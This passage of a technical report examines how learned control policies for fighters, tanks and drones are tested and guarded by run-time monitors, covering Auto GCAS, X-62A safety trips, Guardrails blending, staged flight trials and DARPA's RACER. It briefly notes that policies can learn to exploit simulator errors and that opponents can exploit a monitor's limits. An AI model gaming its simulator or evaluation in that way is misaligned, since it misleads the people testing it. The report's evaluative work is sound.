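Testing of the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that operates most of its fighters. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the accidents in which a controllable F-16 flies into the ground, which cause three quarters of F-16 deaths. The system is still in use, and Air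 Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician working on its components in March 2026.

Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system, was designed first to do no harm, second not to interfere, and third to prevent collisions. It does not activate during landing or refuelling, if the aircraft is too slow for the recovery manoeuvre, or if a system it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, reduce the safety buffers for low flying or turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

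To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that a recovery would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still work. The designer of a policy's monitor faces the same trade-off between acting too early and too late, even when there is no pilot to bother, because an opponent can take advantage of every unnecessary recovery.

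The Auto GCAS record comes from flights by human pilots, who try to avoid the ground, so the system rarely has to act. A policy that has learned to gain an advantage by flying close to its minimum altitude could trigger it many times in one fight. Test reports should therefore record how often the monitor intervened, for how long, and how much it changed the commands.

Other aircraft are harder to avoid than terrain. AFRL has flight-tested a system that prevents both ground and mid-air collisions, but its managers said they could not field it without a suitable data link for aircraft to share their positions. Enemy aircraft will not share theirs, so a monitor for air combat has to rely on its own aircraft's less certain measurements.

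The Auto GCAS backup is one fixed manoeuvre that pilots know from training. In *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to fly the recovery instead, and evaluated it with simulations and expert opinion. The policy could take escape routes that a fixed pull-up cannot, such as turning along a valley. But using it as the backup for another policy would mean relying on one unverified network to catch the errors of another. Hobbs and colleagues describe a way to avoid this by having the learned backup only propose escape paths. A monitor checks each path by simulation before accepting it, and if the next proposal fails, the vehicle uses the last accepted path.

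### The safety trips on the X-62A

The X-62A, the modified F-16 that flew the ACE agents, has a much older system of "safety trips". According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, engineers proved the system in the late 1990s, and the 2022 upgrades that allowed the aircraft to run AI agents left the trips unchanged. They monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The trips worked the same way during the AI-controlled dogfights.

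Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, said the trips protect the aircraft so well that every AI test counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. He also said that after a trip "you have to almost take a breath for a second", because things still seem to get worse before they improve.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) lists examples of what such trips may monitor, including airspeed, g-force, roll rate, the angle at which air meets the wing, and the position and speed of the control surfaces. These limits keep the aircraft controllable and intact. None of the examples concerns another aircraft or the edge of the test range, so an agent could fly towards a collision without setting off any of these trips.

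The trips also limit experiments to part of what the F-16 can do, so that the safety pilot has room to recover. This is sensible for testing, but flights within those limits give no evidence of how the policy would fly beyond them. Each trip also ends the test point, so a policy that often comes close to a limit produces little data.

### Guardrails

In September 2024, researchers used the X-62A to test a gentler method called Guardrails, which blends commands from a pilot or an AI agent with those of a backup (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*). Singletary is the chief executive of 3Laws, which develops safety software of this kind for robots, so the results come from people with an interest in the method.

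The backup is a level 180-degree turn, left or right, whichever is shorter. It takes the aircraft away from a boundary without changing its altitude. Guardrails repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and calculates

h = min { b(x_T), min m(x_t) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T }

where x_t is the predicted state t seconds into the turn, m is the margin to the nearest limit, and T is how far ahead the simulation looks. The function b is zero or more only if the aircraft has completed the turn by then. So h is the smallest margin that the aircraft would have if the backup took over now. The safe set consists of all states in which h is at least zero.

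The aircraft then receives the command

u = (1 − λ) u_policy + λ u_backup,  with  λ = exp(−β max(0, h))

The constant β sets how close to the limit the aircraft must be before the backup has much effect. With β = 1, λ is 0.05 at h = 3, 0.37 at h = 1 and 1 at the limit. If the policy commands a roll of 40 degrees per second towards a boundary and the backup commands 20 away from it, the aircraft still rolls towards the boundary at 18 degrees per second when h is 1. When h is 0.1, λ is 0.90 and the aircraft rolls away at 14 degrees per second.

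The backup has full control at h = 0, the last point from which it can succeed. Singletary and colleagues use this to prove that an aircraft starting in the safe set never leaves it, provided it moves as the model predicts. The calculation needs only a simulation and an average, so it takes less computation than searching for the smallest correction.

Their model leaves out a lot. It treats the aircraft as a point, assumes that the nose always points exactly where the aircraft is going, and ignores wind. The radius of a level turn is

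R = V² / (g tan φ)

where V is the airspeed, φ is the bank angle and g is 9.81 m/s². At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, R is about 2.4 kilometres. An aircraft heading straight for a boundary needs a quarter of a circle, or about 18 seconds, before it stops getting closer. A wind of 20 metres per second towards the boundary would carry it about 370 metres further than the model predicts, so the limit needs a buffer at least that large.

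### The Guardrails flights

The team completed 14 test points in five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits.

| Limit tested | What happened |
|---|---|
| Between 0.2 and 4 g | The pilot asked for far more, and the aircraft briefly exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
| Between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | The aircraft stayed inside but bobbed up and down near the floor |
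| A virtual boundary, or geofence | The aircraft turned to fly alongside it while the pilot kept trying to roll towards it |
| Boundary, altitude floor and g together, for ten minutes | The aircraft respected the boundary and the floor, with slight g overshoots |

The g overshoots occurred because Guardrails simply capped the g-force it commanded. In the model, the aircraft approaches a commanded value without overshooting it, but the real aircraft does overshoot. Singletary and colleagues suggest commanding a slightly lower maximum or using a better model. They report a 100% success rate despite the overshoots, so an evaluator should ask what counted as success before comparing such figures. An overshoot of a fraction of a g matters little at 4 g, but could matter if the limit were set by the wing's strength.

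The blend caused the bobbing. As the pilot pushed towards the floor, λ rose and the backup lifted the aircraft. Then λ fell and the pilot pushed it down again. Giving the backup more control near the limit would reduce the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control there. λ never reached 1 during the altitude test, but it stayed close to 1 alongside the geofence, where the pilot had almost no control.

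Singletary and colleagues list other limitations. Guardrails began to intervene quite far from the altitude floor, which restricted the pilot more than necessary. The turn away from the geofence could have been more gradual. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, and Guardrails did not control its speed or protect it from other aircraft. Both gaps would matter in a dogfight, where hard turns use up speed and the opponent may be a few hundred metres away. The backup turn also assumes that the aircraft is banked less than 90 degrees, but fighters often roll past that in combat.

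The flights show that blending can hold a real fighter close to its limits while a pilot tries to break them, but they are weaker evidence about an AI agent. The pilot tried methods that a person would think of, and could feel the aircraft resisting. A policy may send 50 commands a second, and if it trained without Guardrails, its training never included an aircraft that carries out only part of a command. It might respond with larger commands, which could make the bobbing worse. Tests with an actual policy, trained with Guardrails in its simulator, would show whether this happens.

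### Failures between the policy and the monitor

Even if the policy and the monitor both work, the connections between them can fail. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues examined a planned flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would steer an aircraft into formation behind a crewed one. A filter would use the smallest-correction method to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test range. Safety trips would protect the aircraft itself, and a safety pilot would oversee it all.

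The researchers took each signal in the system and asked what would happen if it were wrong, missing, early or late. Many of the failures they found have nothing to do with machine learning:

- **No command arrives from the policy.** The filter should reuse the last command or, if there has never been one, continue the current manoeuvre.
- **The filter takes too long.** Its answer arrives after the moment when the aircraft needed it. The filter and the aircraft can also fall out of step if they use different clocks.
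- **The units differ.** If the filter sends a speed of 300 in feet per second and the aircraft reads it as knots, the aircraft will try to fly almost 70% too fast.
- **No safe command exists.** The filter should alert the pilot instead of sending its best guess.
- **Someone turns the filter back on too late.** The aircraft may already be outside the range or too close to the other aircraft, where the filter's guarantee does not apply. The controls should warn the crew first.
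- **The filter breaks another limit.** An escape manoeuvre that avoids a collision may set off a safety trip or exceed what the pilot's body can stand.

The most serious failure is a wrong measurement of the aircraft's position or motion. The policy, the filter and the trips all receive the same data, so all three layers of protection fail together. If the navigation system places the aircraft 500 metres from its true position, for example, the filter will pass a dangerous command as safe. The only independent check left in the analysis is the pilots' view out of the window.

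Many of the proposed remedies depend on the safety pilot. If the filter stops working, the system gives the pilot control. The filter doesn't account for the turbulent wake behind the other aircraft, so the pilot has to watch for it. Hobbs and colleagues describe their requirements as work in progress and limit them to a flight test in daylight and clear weather, with no opponent and a lead aircraft flying a planned route. Anyone adapting the analysis to an uncrewed aircraft in combat would have to replace the pilot in each of these remedies.

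### When no backup is safe

A monitor protects the vehicle only from dangers that its designers described in terms it can measure. The standard backup for a ground vehicle is to stop, which is nearly always right for a delivery robot or a tank on a test range. But a tank that stops in the open under fire becomes easier to hit, even though it satisfies every limit on speed, slope and distance. If the policy tends to reach those limits while manoeuvring hard to escape, the monitor will stop the tank when it most needs to move.

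Designers could have the tank slow down instead, or reverse along ground it has just crossed. But reversing is dangerous if infantry are following, and choosing between the options requires knowing where the enemy is. A backup that makes that choice needs its own tactical judgement, which makes it harder to verify and brings back the problem that run-time assurance was supposed to avoid. A simpler solution is to let the crew or a commander select the backup before each phase of a mission, much as F-16 pilots select the buffers on Auto GCAS. An evaluator should ask who selects the backup and whether the team tested every option on the vehicle.

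An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to take over when a safety limit trips, and jamming may cut off the operator on the ground. The aircraft can circle only until it runs out of fuel, so the safe set must include only states that leave enough fuel to get home. Circling also makes it predictable. The designers must decide in advance what ends the backup manoeuvre. If control returns to the policy automatically, the policy may head straight back to the same limit. If the aircraft waits for a person's approval and the link is down, it will keep circling.

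Auto GCAS switches itself off when a system it depends on fails, which makes sense because a conscious pilot is normally there to keep flying. On an uncrewed aircraft, the same rule would remove the limits on the policy just when the policy is also likely to be working from bad data.

Limits can also conflict. For example, an aircraft may be about to hit the ground and about to leave its permitted airspace, with no manoeuvre that prevents both. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, even if that means crossing the boundary. In peacetime, avoiding the ground should clearly come first. Near a hostile border, someone with the authority to decide should set which limit takes priority before the flight.

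An opponent can exploit the limits too. If it learns that the aircraft never descends below a certain altitude, it can escape by going lower. If it learns that the aircraft always turns away from a possible collision, it can fly straight at the aircraft to make it break off an attack. Developers who train attackers against the policy should therefore train them against the policy and monitor together, since an enemy will face both.

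However the limits are set, they don't check whether a manoeuvre is tactically sound. A monitor can stop a drone from hitting a hillside, but every command may still be within the limits when the drone is pursuing the wrong aircraft or following a decoy into an ambush.

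## Testing in stages on fighter aircraft

Developers test a policy in stages, replacing something simulated with something real at each stage, to find out whether it fights well and behaves as it did in the simulator. Shield AI tested its X-62A agents in software simulation, then in hardware-in-the-loop tests, and then in supervised flight. DARPA's ACE programme had also planned to fly subscale aircraft, which are smaller and cheaper, before the full-size one.

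### What each stage can reveal

| Stage | What it can reveal that the one before cannot | Results that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | Whether the policy can do the task at all | A missed pass mark, a broken safety limit, or a sharp drop in score in a second simulator |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Late or missing data, mismatched units, a computer too slow for the policy | A missed deadline, or a bad command that the monitor lets through |
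| Subscale aircraft | Effects of wind, sensor noise and radio dropouts | Growing oscillations, or flights that the simulator cannot reproduce |
| Full-size aircraft, simulated opponent | How the real airframe, engine and flight controls respond | A takeover by the safety pilot, or an unexplained difference from simulation |
| Full-size aircraft, crewed opponent | How the policy copes with a person who reacts to it | A breach of the minimum altitude or separation |

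Developers publish few of their stopping rules, so the last column is partly a judgement. Shield AI, which does publish some pass marks, expected an agent to kill its opponent in more than 90% of offensive matches and die in fewer than 10% of defensive ones before a live flight. It also measured smoothness of control, use of g and gun accuracy. The percentages mean little because Shield AI does not identify the opponents. If an agent fails, the developers need to find the cause before retraining it, because retraining until it passes the same test also selects for behaviour that benefits from simulator errors.

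A hardware-in-the-loop test is good at finding the mundane faults that ruin early flights. It would probably have shown that the fixed-wing drone's clock never restarted, provided the team left the program running while switching the policy's control on and off.

Subscale aircraft add real air, but they also fly differently. The radius of a level turn grows with the square of the airspeed V. A quarter-scale aircraft making a quarter-size turn at the same bank angle therefore has to fly at half the speed, and it finishes the turn in half the time:

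V_small / V_full = t_small / t_full = √(1/4) = 1/2

A subscale aircraft completes a turn in half the time the full-size aircraft takes, so a policy that makes 50 decisions a second makes half as many per turn. The small aircraft also never approaches the speed of sound, where the airflow changes. A subscale flight is therefore better evidence about software, sensors and wind than about how a fighter will handle.

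ACE skipped this stage and went straight to the X-62A, which DARPA says saved a year or more. This was reasonable even with what a test pilot described to The Air Current as "completely unproven robots", because the X-62A's safety trips and safety pilot already limited the danger that subscale flights are meant to limit. ACE is not a precedent for developers whose full-size aircraft lack that protection.

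### What was real in each trial

Trials on full-size fighters since 2022 vary widely in how much the test team simulated. Have Remy and Have Heat are projects of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, which operates the X-62A.

| Trial | Opponent | Source of the agent's data about it | Weapons | On board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | Simulation | Simulated | Safety pilot |
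| X-62A dogfights, September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Supplied directly, without the X-62A's own sensors | Simulated | Two pilots |
| X-62A, Have Remy, autumn 2025 | Simulated missile | Simulation | None reported | Two crew |
| X-62A, Have Heat, April 2026 | Real T-38 jet | Real infrared sensor | None reported | Safety pilot |
| VENOM F-16, mid-2026 | None reported | Not published | None reported | Pilot with a control switch |
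| Gripen E with Centaur, May and June 2025 | Crewed Gripen D on the third flight | Gripen E's own sensors | Agent cued the pilot to fire | Safety pilot |
| Gripen E with Saab's agents, announced November 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

### The X-62A campaign of 2022 and 2023

The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that two programmes shared 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. ACE's agents practised dogfighting against AI-controlled simulated aircraft. The laboratory's own agents fought a simulated adversary beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors rather than their eyes. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied agents for ACE.

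A simulated opponent lets a real aircraft manoeuvre hard without the risk of hitting another aircraft, but it leaves out the physics of a real opponent and any error in measuring the opponent's position. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which DARPA did not specify.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against crewed F-16s. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes tests that began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to offensive, nose-to-nose engagements. Starting with defence makes sense because the human pilot is then usually the one closing in and can break off, whereas in a nose-to-nose pass the agent is closing in too.

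The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which is probably their combined speed, since they were flying towards each other. At that rate they would close the gap in 1.1 seconds, which leaves a safety pilot very little time to recognise a mistake and react.

According to Kohler, the safety pilots never used the switch that disengages the AI while they were in the dogfights. This is good evidence that the agents did nothing the pilots judged immediately dangerous. It does not show how often an automatic safety trip disconnected an agent, or how often someone called off an engagement because an aircraft had reached a separation or altitude limit, and officials have published neither number. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* cites a DARPA video for the claim that the X-62A never violated human norms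 for safe flight, but a video is weaker evidence than a test report.

The total number of test flights is uncertain. Kohler gives 21 for the campaign, and Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) dates them from December 2022 to September 2023, which would include the dogfights. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 before the dogfights, which would make the total higher.

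Officials also withheld the ratio of wins to losses on national security grounds. Hefron argued that asking who won missed the purpose of the tests, which was to show that a team could test such agents safely in air combat. That fairly describes what the campaign achieved, but it leaves outsiders with almost no evidence of how well the agents fight.

The closest thing to a public result came in May 2024, when Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A against an F-16 whose pilot had 2,000 to 3,000 hours of experience. Three versions of the AI flew 10 to 12 situations in total. Kendall called it "roughly an even fight", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In F-16 Dogfight, AI and Human Pilots Are ‘Roughly an Even Fight’*. He thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot, and said it was not ready to deploy. His comparison is only an impression,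 based on about four situations per version.

Hefron said the AI had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation. The live fights were even, and the reality gap is only one possible reason. Before the live fights, engineers added rules against overloading the airframe, which the early simulations lacked. The live fights also had a high minimum altitude and a minimum separation, and the pilots and agents had changed. The published accounts don't give enough information to work out how much each difference contributed.

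### Changing the software between flights

Kohler reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across the 21 flights. Colonel James Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's commandant, said that engineers could load changes while the aircraft waited to take off and that crews could switch between versions of an agent in the air.

Fast updates let pilots report a problem after one flight and see a correction on the next, as happened when Shield AI's agents closed in too aggressively. Switching versions in the air also allows a fairer comparison, because both can face the same opponent in the same weather within minutes of each other. The opponent still learns as the flight goes on, so the test team should vary which version goes first.

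Results from one version of a policy may not hold for the next. Suppose a team flies ten encounters on each of 21 flights and changes the policy between flights. It has 210 encounters, but only ten with the final policy. The other 200 still show that the aircraft, the interface and the safety trips work together, provided those stayed the same. They are much weaker evidence about the final policy's tactics, because one change to a reward can alter how a policy attacks.

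Kohler does not say how many of the changed lines were in the agents and how many were in the surrounding software. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called the design of the unchanged safety trips key to flying updated agents again within hours. Because the trips stay the same, the argument for the aircraft's safety still holds when the policy changes, but the trips provide no evidence that the policy is good.

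A sensible compromise is to change the software freely while the team is still learning, then freeze it and fly new test points that count as evidence. The team needs to record the exact weights and software used for every test point. If a late fix is unavoidable, the team can rerun all the earlier test points in simulation and repeat in flight those the fix is most likely to affect.

### Have Remy

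Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, first gave its own AI direct control of the X-62A in Have Remy, where the AI's task was to evade a missile. Aerospace America gives the fullest account, based on interviews with participants.

The company trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations with randomised conditions. The best moved up to medium-fidelity and then high-fidelity simulators. At the high-fidelity stage, Test Pilot School students sat in a cockpit and watched the agents perform the manoeuvres planned for the real flights. At least five agents went on to about six flights in autumn 2025.

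Selecting agents in a better simulator than the one they were trained in is a useful precaution. An agent that scores well by exploiting an error in the training simulator will probably lose that advantage in one that lacks the error. An agent that exploits an error shared by all the simulators would still be selected.

In the flight tests, the crew took off manually, chose a scenario and an agent on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent flew until it evaded the missile, was hit, or exceeded the safety parameters, and then the crew took over. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) says the on-board AI detected the missile, but both the missile and the warning were simulated, so the flights did not test detection. The published accounts describe only manoeuvres, but The Aviationist notes that evading a missile in combat can also involve flares, chaff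 and jamming.

Most of those manoeuvres were what the pilots expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. Once, an agent turned left by banking right and pushing, so the crew floated out of their seats. First Lieutenant James Wang, who was on board for some tests, described one flight as "extremely nauseating".

Like the fixed-wing drone's yawing, the outside turn may have been learned in simulation, in which case it was not a transfer failure. Training in simulation does not discourage manoeuvres that make a pilot sick unless someone adds a penalty for them. The turn might even be a good manoeuvre on an uncrewed aircraft.

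Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" over more than 100 test points. The company also tested monitors that assess how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation, but it does not explain how they work. A simple version would start a simulation from the aircraft's current state, let the same agent fly the real and simulated aircraft for a few seconds, and measure how far their paths separate. Unlike command replay, this would include the agent's corrections. A steadily growing gap would indicate that the simulator no longer predicted the agent's behaviour.

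Lockheed Martin has published no measurements from these monitors, so "robust" is the company's own assessment. The participants told Aerospace America that the methods had worked, and that the evasion rate was not the point because some scenarios were impossible to survive. That is reasonable, but a team can account for impossible scenarios by comparing each flight with simulations of the same encounter. If the agent escapes in 60% of those simulations and in 58% of the matching flights, the transfer is good, however hard the missile was to evade.

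*Burning Down the Miracles*, from Autonomy Global, adds that the agents pulled just under 6 g and needed no pilot intervention. Six g was apparently the limit for these flights. An F-16 can turn much harder, so the results do not cover the hardest turns it could make in combat. "No intervention" needs a definition, because the crew took control after every run, including any in which the agent exceeded the safety parameters. The number of runs that exceeded them is not public.

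In an earlier series of flights, described in Defense Advancement's *AI-Powered Flight Tests for Air-to-Air Missions*, Lockheed Martin ran eight test cases per flight against a virtual adversary. The company again reported "clean" transfer without giving figures.

### Intercepts with a real infrared sensor

In all the X-62A trials up to Have Remy, the agent got its opponent's position from a source other than the aircraft's own sensors. In 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, written by a test pilot, listed the lack of real sensors among the aircraft's main limitations, along with uncooperative opponents and contested conditions.

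In the Have Heat tests in April 2026, the X-62A carried a Legion Pod, which tracks aircraft by their heat, and an AI agent used the pod's data to intercept a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Integration and ground testing took three months.

This trial is a harder test of transfer than Have Remy, because infrared data are noisy and can disappear. An infrared tracker also measures a target's direction much better than its distance, so an agent trained on exact positions would have to handle a new kind of error. The trial shows that the chain from sensor to flight controls can work on a real fighter.

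How reliably the system works is unclear. Lockheed Martin, which supplied the agent and the pod, reports the figure of 27 but not the number of attempts. The result would be impressive if there were 28 attempts, but not if there were 60. The company also does not say whether the T-38 tried to escape, how often the pod lost it, or whether clouds or other aircraft were nearby. The Air Force's account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, confirms that the agents intercepted an airborne target but gives no count. Lockheed Martin also calls the X-62A an operational combat aircraft, although it is a one-of-a-kind test aircraft.

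A parallel project, Have Holidays, put another developer's agent on the X-62A and tested new safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. The Air Force has published no results for either.

### VENOM

VENOM moves this kind of testing onto ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an AI agent was controlling one in flight at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software, and the pilot can flip a switch to move between human and AI control.

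The core software is unchanged, so earlier evidence about the F-16 itself should still apply. The X-62A's safety record is harder to apply to VENOM because it depended partly on the safety trips, and DARPA's announcement mentions the pilot's switch but no equivalent trips. Anyone judging VENOM flights should find out what protects the aircraft before the pilot reaches the switch.

DARPA describes the flights as a test of infrastructure and gives no results against an opponent. The next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, will use several of the F-16s to test agents together beyond visual range. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and a DARPA programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI performs in the confusion of war. Teamwork also complicates training. Dantas and colleagues note that research on larger formations still rewards each agent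 individually, so no part of an agent's reward depends on its ally.

### Gripen E

The Swedish trials combined real opponents with real sensors earlier than the X-62A trials did. On 3 June 2025, in the third flight with Helsing's Centaur agent, a Gripen E faced a crewed Gripen D beyond visual range. According to The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*, the Gripen E's own sensors supplied the targeting data. Nordic Defence Sector reports that a safety pilot was ready to take over. Saab and Helsing called the flights successful but published no scores or comparison with simulation, and three flights can show little more than that the integration works.

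In November 2026 Saab announced that agents it had built itself had also controlled a Gripen E beyond visual range. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports Saab's statement that real flights have "validated" this capability. The statement does not describe the opponent, give the number of engagements or specify what the agent had to achieve to pass.

Peter Nilsson, who heads Saab's advanced programmes, went further and told journalists that the agents were ready for operational deployment. He said the only delay was the customer's ability to absorb them, which might take "months, or single digits of years". AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that Saab had been testing its agents on the Gripen E for around two years. That would put the first tests before Centaur's first flight, but the testing also covered tasks such as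 assessing battle damage, so the early agents may have advised the pilot rather than flown the aircraft. If so, those early tests would be weak evidence that agents are ready to control the aircraft in operations.

The Gripen E keeps mission software separate from flight-critical functions, so Saab can update an agent without touching the code that keeps the aircraft flying. A new computing centre lets Saab simulate a one-hour flight a billion times in the time it once took to simulate 1,200. Running more simulations produces better tactics for the simulated world, but it does not make the simulation more accurate. Saab needs flight data to do that, and it has not published any.

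### Uncrewed combat aircraft

Flights of uncrewed fighters have so far produced more public evidence about autopilots and interfaces than about learned tactics. According to The Aviationist, the current generation can taxi, take off, patrol between set waypoints and land, and later generations should be able to handle tasks such as evading missiles.

On 6 April 2026 a General Atomics YFQ-42A, one of the US Air Force's new uncrewed fighters, crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software and held a joint review with the Air Force, and the YFQ-42A was flying again by 21 May.

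The accident shows that conventional software beneath a policy can fail on an aircraft type that had been flying since August 2025. It is not evidence that learned tactics are dangerous, because the company's account mentions no tactical policy. A hardware-in-the-loop test can miss a weight error if the simulated aircraft and the autopilot both use the same wrong figure. Weighing the loaded aircraft and comparing the result with the autopilot's figure is an independent check.

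Lockheed Martin expects to move its missile-evasion software to uncrewed aircraft. These have nobody on board to take over after each run, as the Have Remy crews did, and a different airframe will respond differently to the same commands. The X-62A can serve as an intermediate step, because engineers can program it to imitate the handling of other aircraft, including the uncrewed MQ-20, while a safety pilot sits on board. Any errors in the model of the other aircraft will also affect the imitation, so the policy still has to be tested on the real aircraft.

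## Testing on tanks, other ground vehicles, drones and boats

Ground varies more from place to place than air, which behaves much the same over Florida as over California. Soil changes under a vehicle's tracks, and the software also has to interpret what the sensors detect ahead, such as tall grass that may or may not hide a rock. In AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles*, Stuart Young, who managed DARPA's off-road driving programme, RACER, mentions barbed-wire fences, which the software had no category for even though a vehicle should clearly avoid them.

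Ditches are hard to see for a geometric reason. On flat ground, a sensor at height h and distance R from a ditch of width w can see the far wall only down to a depth of

depth = w h / R

Suppose the sensor is 2 metres up, the ditch is 1 metre wide, and the vehicle takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². The vehicle needs 14.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s, and at that distance only the top 14 cm of the far wall is visible to the sensor. From 15 m/s it needs 31 metres, where only 6 cm is visible. *AlphaTruck* (2026) gives a speed limit of about 10 m/s for a one-fifth-scale off-road truck. Above that speed, motion smears the sensor data and the sensors do not see far enough ahead.

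People on foot are also hard to simulate, because a soldier may lie down in the grass or step behind a reversing vehicle. Test teams usually keep people away, which is sensible but leaves that danger untested. A supervisor in a following vehicle can't feel the test vehicle begin to slide and has to send any order to stop by radio.

### RACER's distances and speeds

RACER ran from 2021 until early 2026. It used a 2-ton wheeled buggy and a 12-ton, 20-foot tracked vehicle that steers like a tank. DARPA gave the teams identical buggies, sensors and computers, so differences in results came mostly from software. The figures below come from DARPA (2022), DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) and DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024).

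| Trial | Vehicle | Distance | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022, California | Buggy | Over 40 runs of about 2 miles | Just under 20 mph |
| March 2023, California | Buggy, nobody on board | 246 miles in over 55 runs | About 25 mph |
| Late 2023, Texas | Buggy, nobody on board | Over 150 miles in over 30 runs | 30 mph |
| Late 2023, Texas | 12-ton tracked vehicle | Over 30 miles, following a route | Not given |

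Average speeds were much lower. In March 2023 the buggies covered their 246 miles in 24.6 hours, an average of 10 mph (16 km/h). Young wanted the vehicles to be at least as fast as an M1 Abrams tank, which he estimated averages about 28 km/h off road.

DARPA's goals for the first phase were an average speed of 18 km/h and no more than one intervention every 2 km. That limit would allow almost 200 interventions over 246 miles. DARPA reports that interventions fell as speeds rose, but gives no count.

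The Texas trial was a better test of transfer because the teams had never driven in the area, had no sensor recordings from it and got no practice runs. Their buggies did as well at night as by day. But the teams could improve their software during the experiment, so the later runs were not entirely on unfamiliar ground.

The tracked vehicle's 30 miles are weaker evidence because it was following a route to test its low-level control. The runs do not show that the buggies' full driving software also worked on a vehicle six times as heavy. In October 2025 the vehicle performed a mine-clearing task in an Army exercise at Fort Hood, where Janes reports that it towed a trailer for the first time. A trailer changes how a vehicle turns and brakes, so a team cannot assume that results from earlier runs still hold.

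RACER came closest to being tested against a reacting enemy in November 2025, when soldiers who play the opposing force at the National Training Center sent its buggies on long-range reconnaissance during a live exercise. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) quotes a sergeant who was pleased with the system, but does not report how many vehicles finished, needed help or were discovered.

Young suggested that such vehicles could replace scouts who go 12 or 15 km into enemy territory. At one intervention every 2 km, a 15 km trip would need 7.5 on average. If interventions happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of needing none is

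P = e^(−15/2) ≈ 0.0006

A 90% chance of needing none would require a rate of about one every 142 km. RACER's software had probably improved far beyond its first-phase goal by 2025, but without the final rate, nobody outside the programme can tell how close it came to one every 142 km.

### What these vehicles learn

Most of the learning in RACER is in perception. Young lists deep learning, self-supervised learning and inverse reinforcement learning. In self-supervised learning, the vehicle learns from its own driving. Inverse reinforcement learning works out from examples of human driving which ground a good driver prefers, and conventional planning software can then use these preferences to choose a path.

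*TravSUITE* (2026) describes this arrangement on a full-size all-terrain vehicle. A learned model estimates how costly each patch of ground is to cross. A planner called MPPI then simulates many slightly different sequences of steering and throttle commands, adds up the cost of each resulting path, and averages the sequences:

u = Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ,  with  wᵢ ∝ exp(−Sᵢ / λ)

Here uᵢ is one sequence, Sᵢ is its cost, and λ sets how strongly the planner favours low-cost sequences. With λ = 1 and two sequences with costs of 10 and 12, the first gets 88% of the weight. The planner predicts movement with a vehicle model that engineers wrote, which includes throttle and steering lag.

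Other research systems have a similar division. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 1,130 km of human driving to map passable ground from satellite images and other overhead data. *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a continuous 5.5 km run averaging 27 km/h.

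| System | Learned part | What plans and steers |
|---|---|---|
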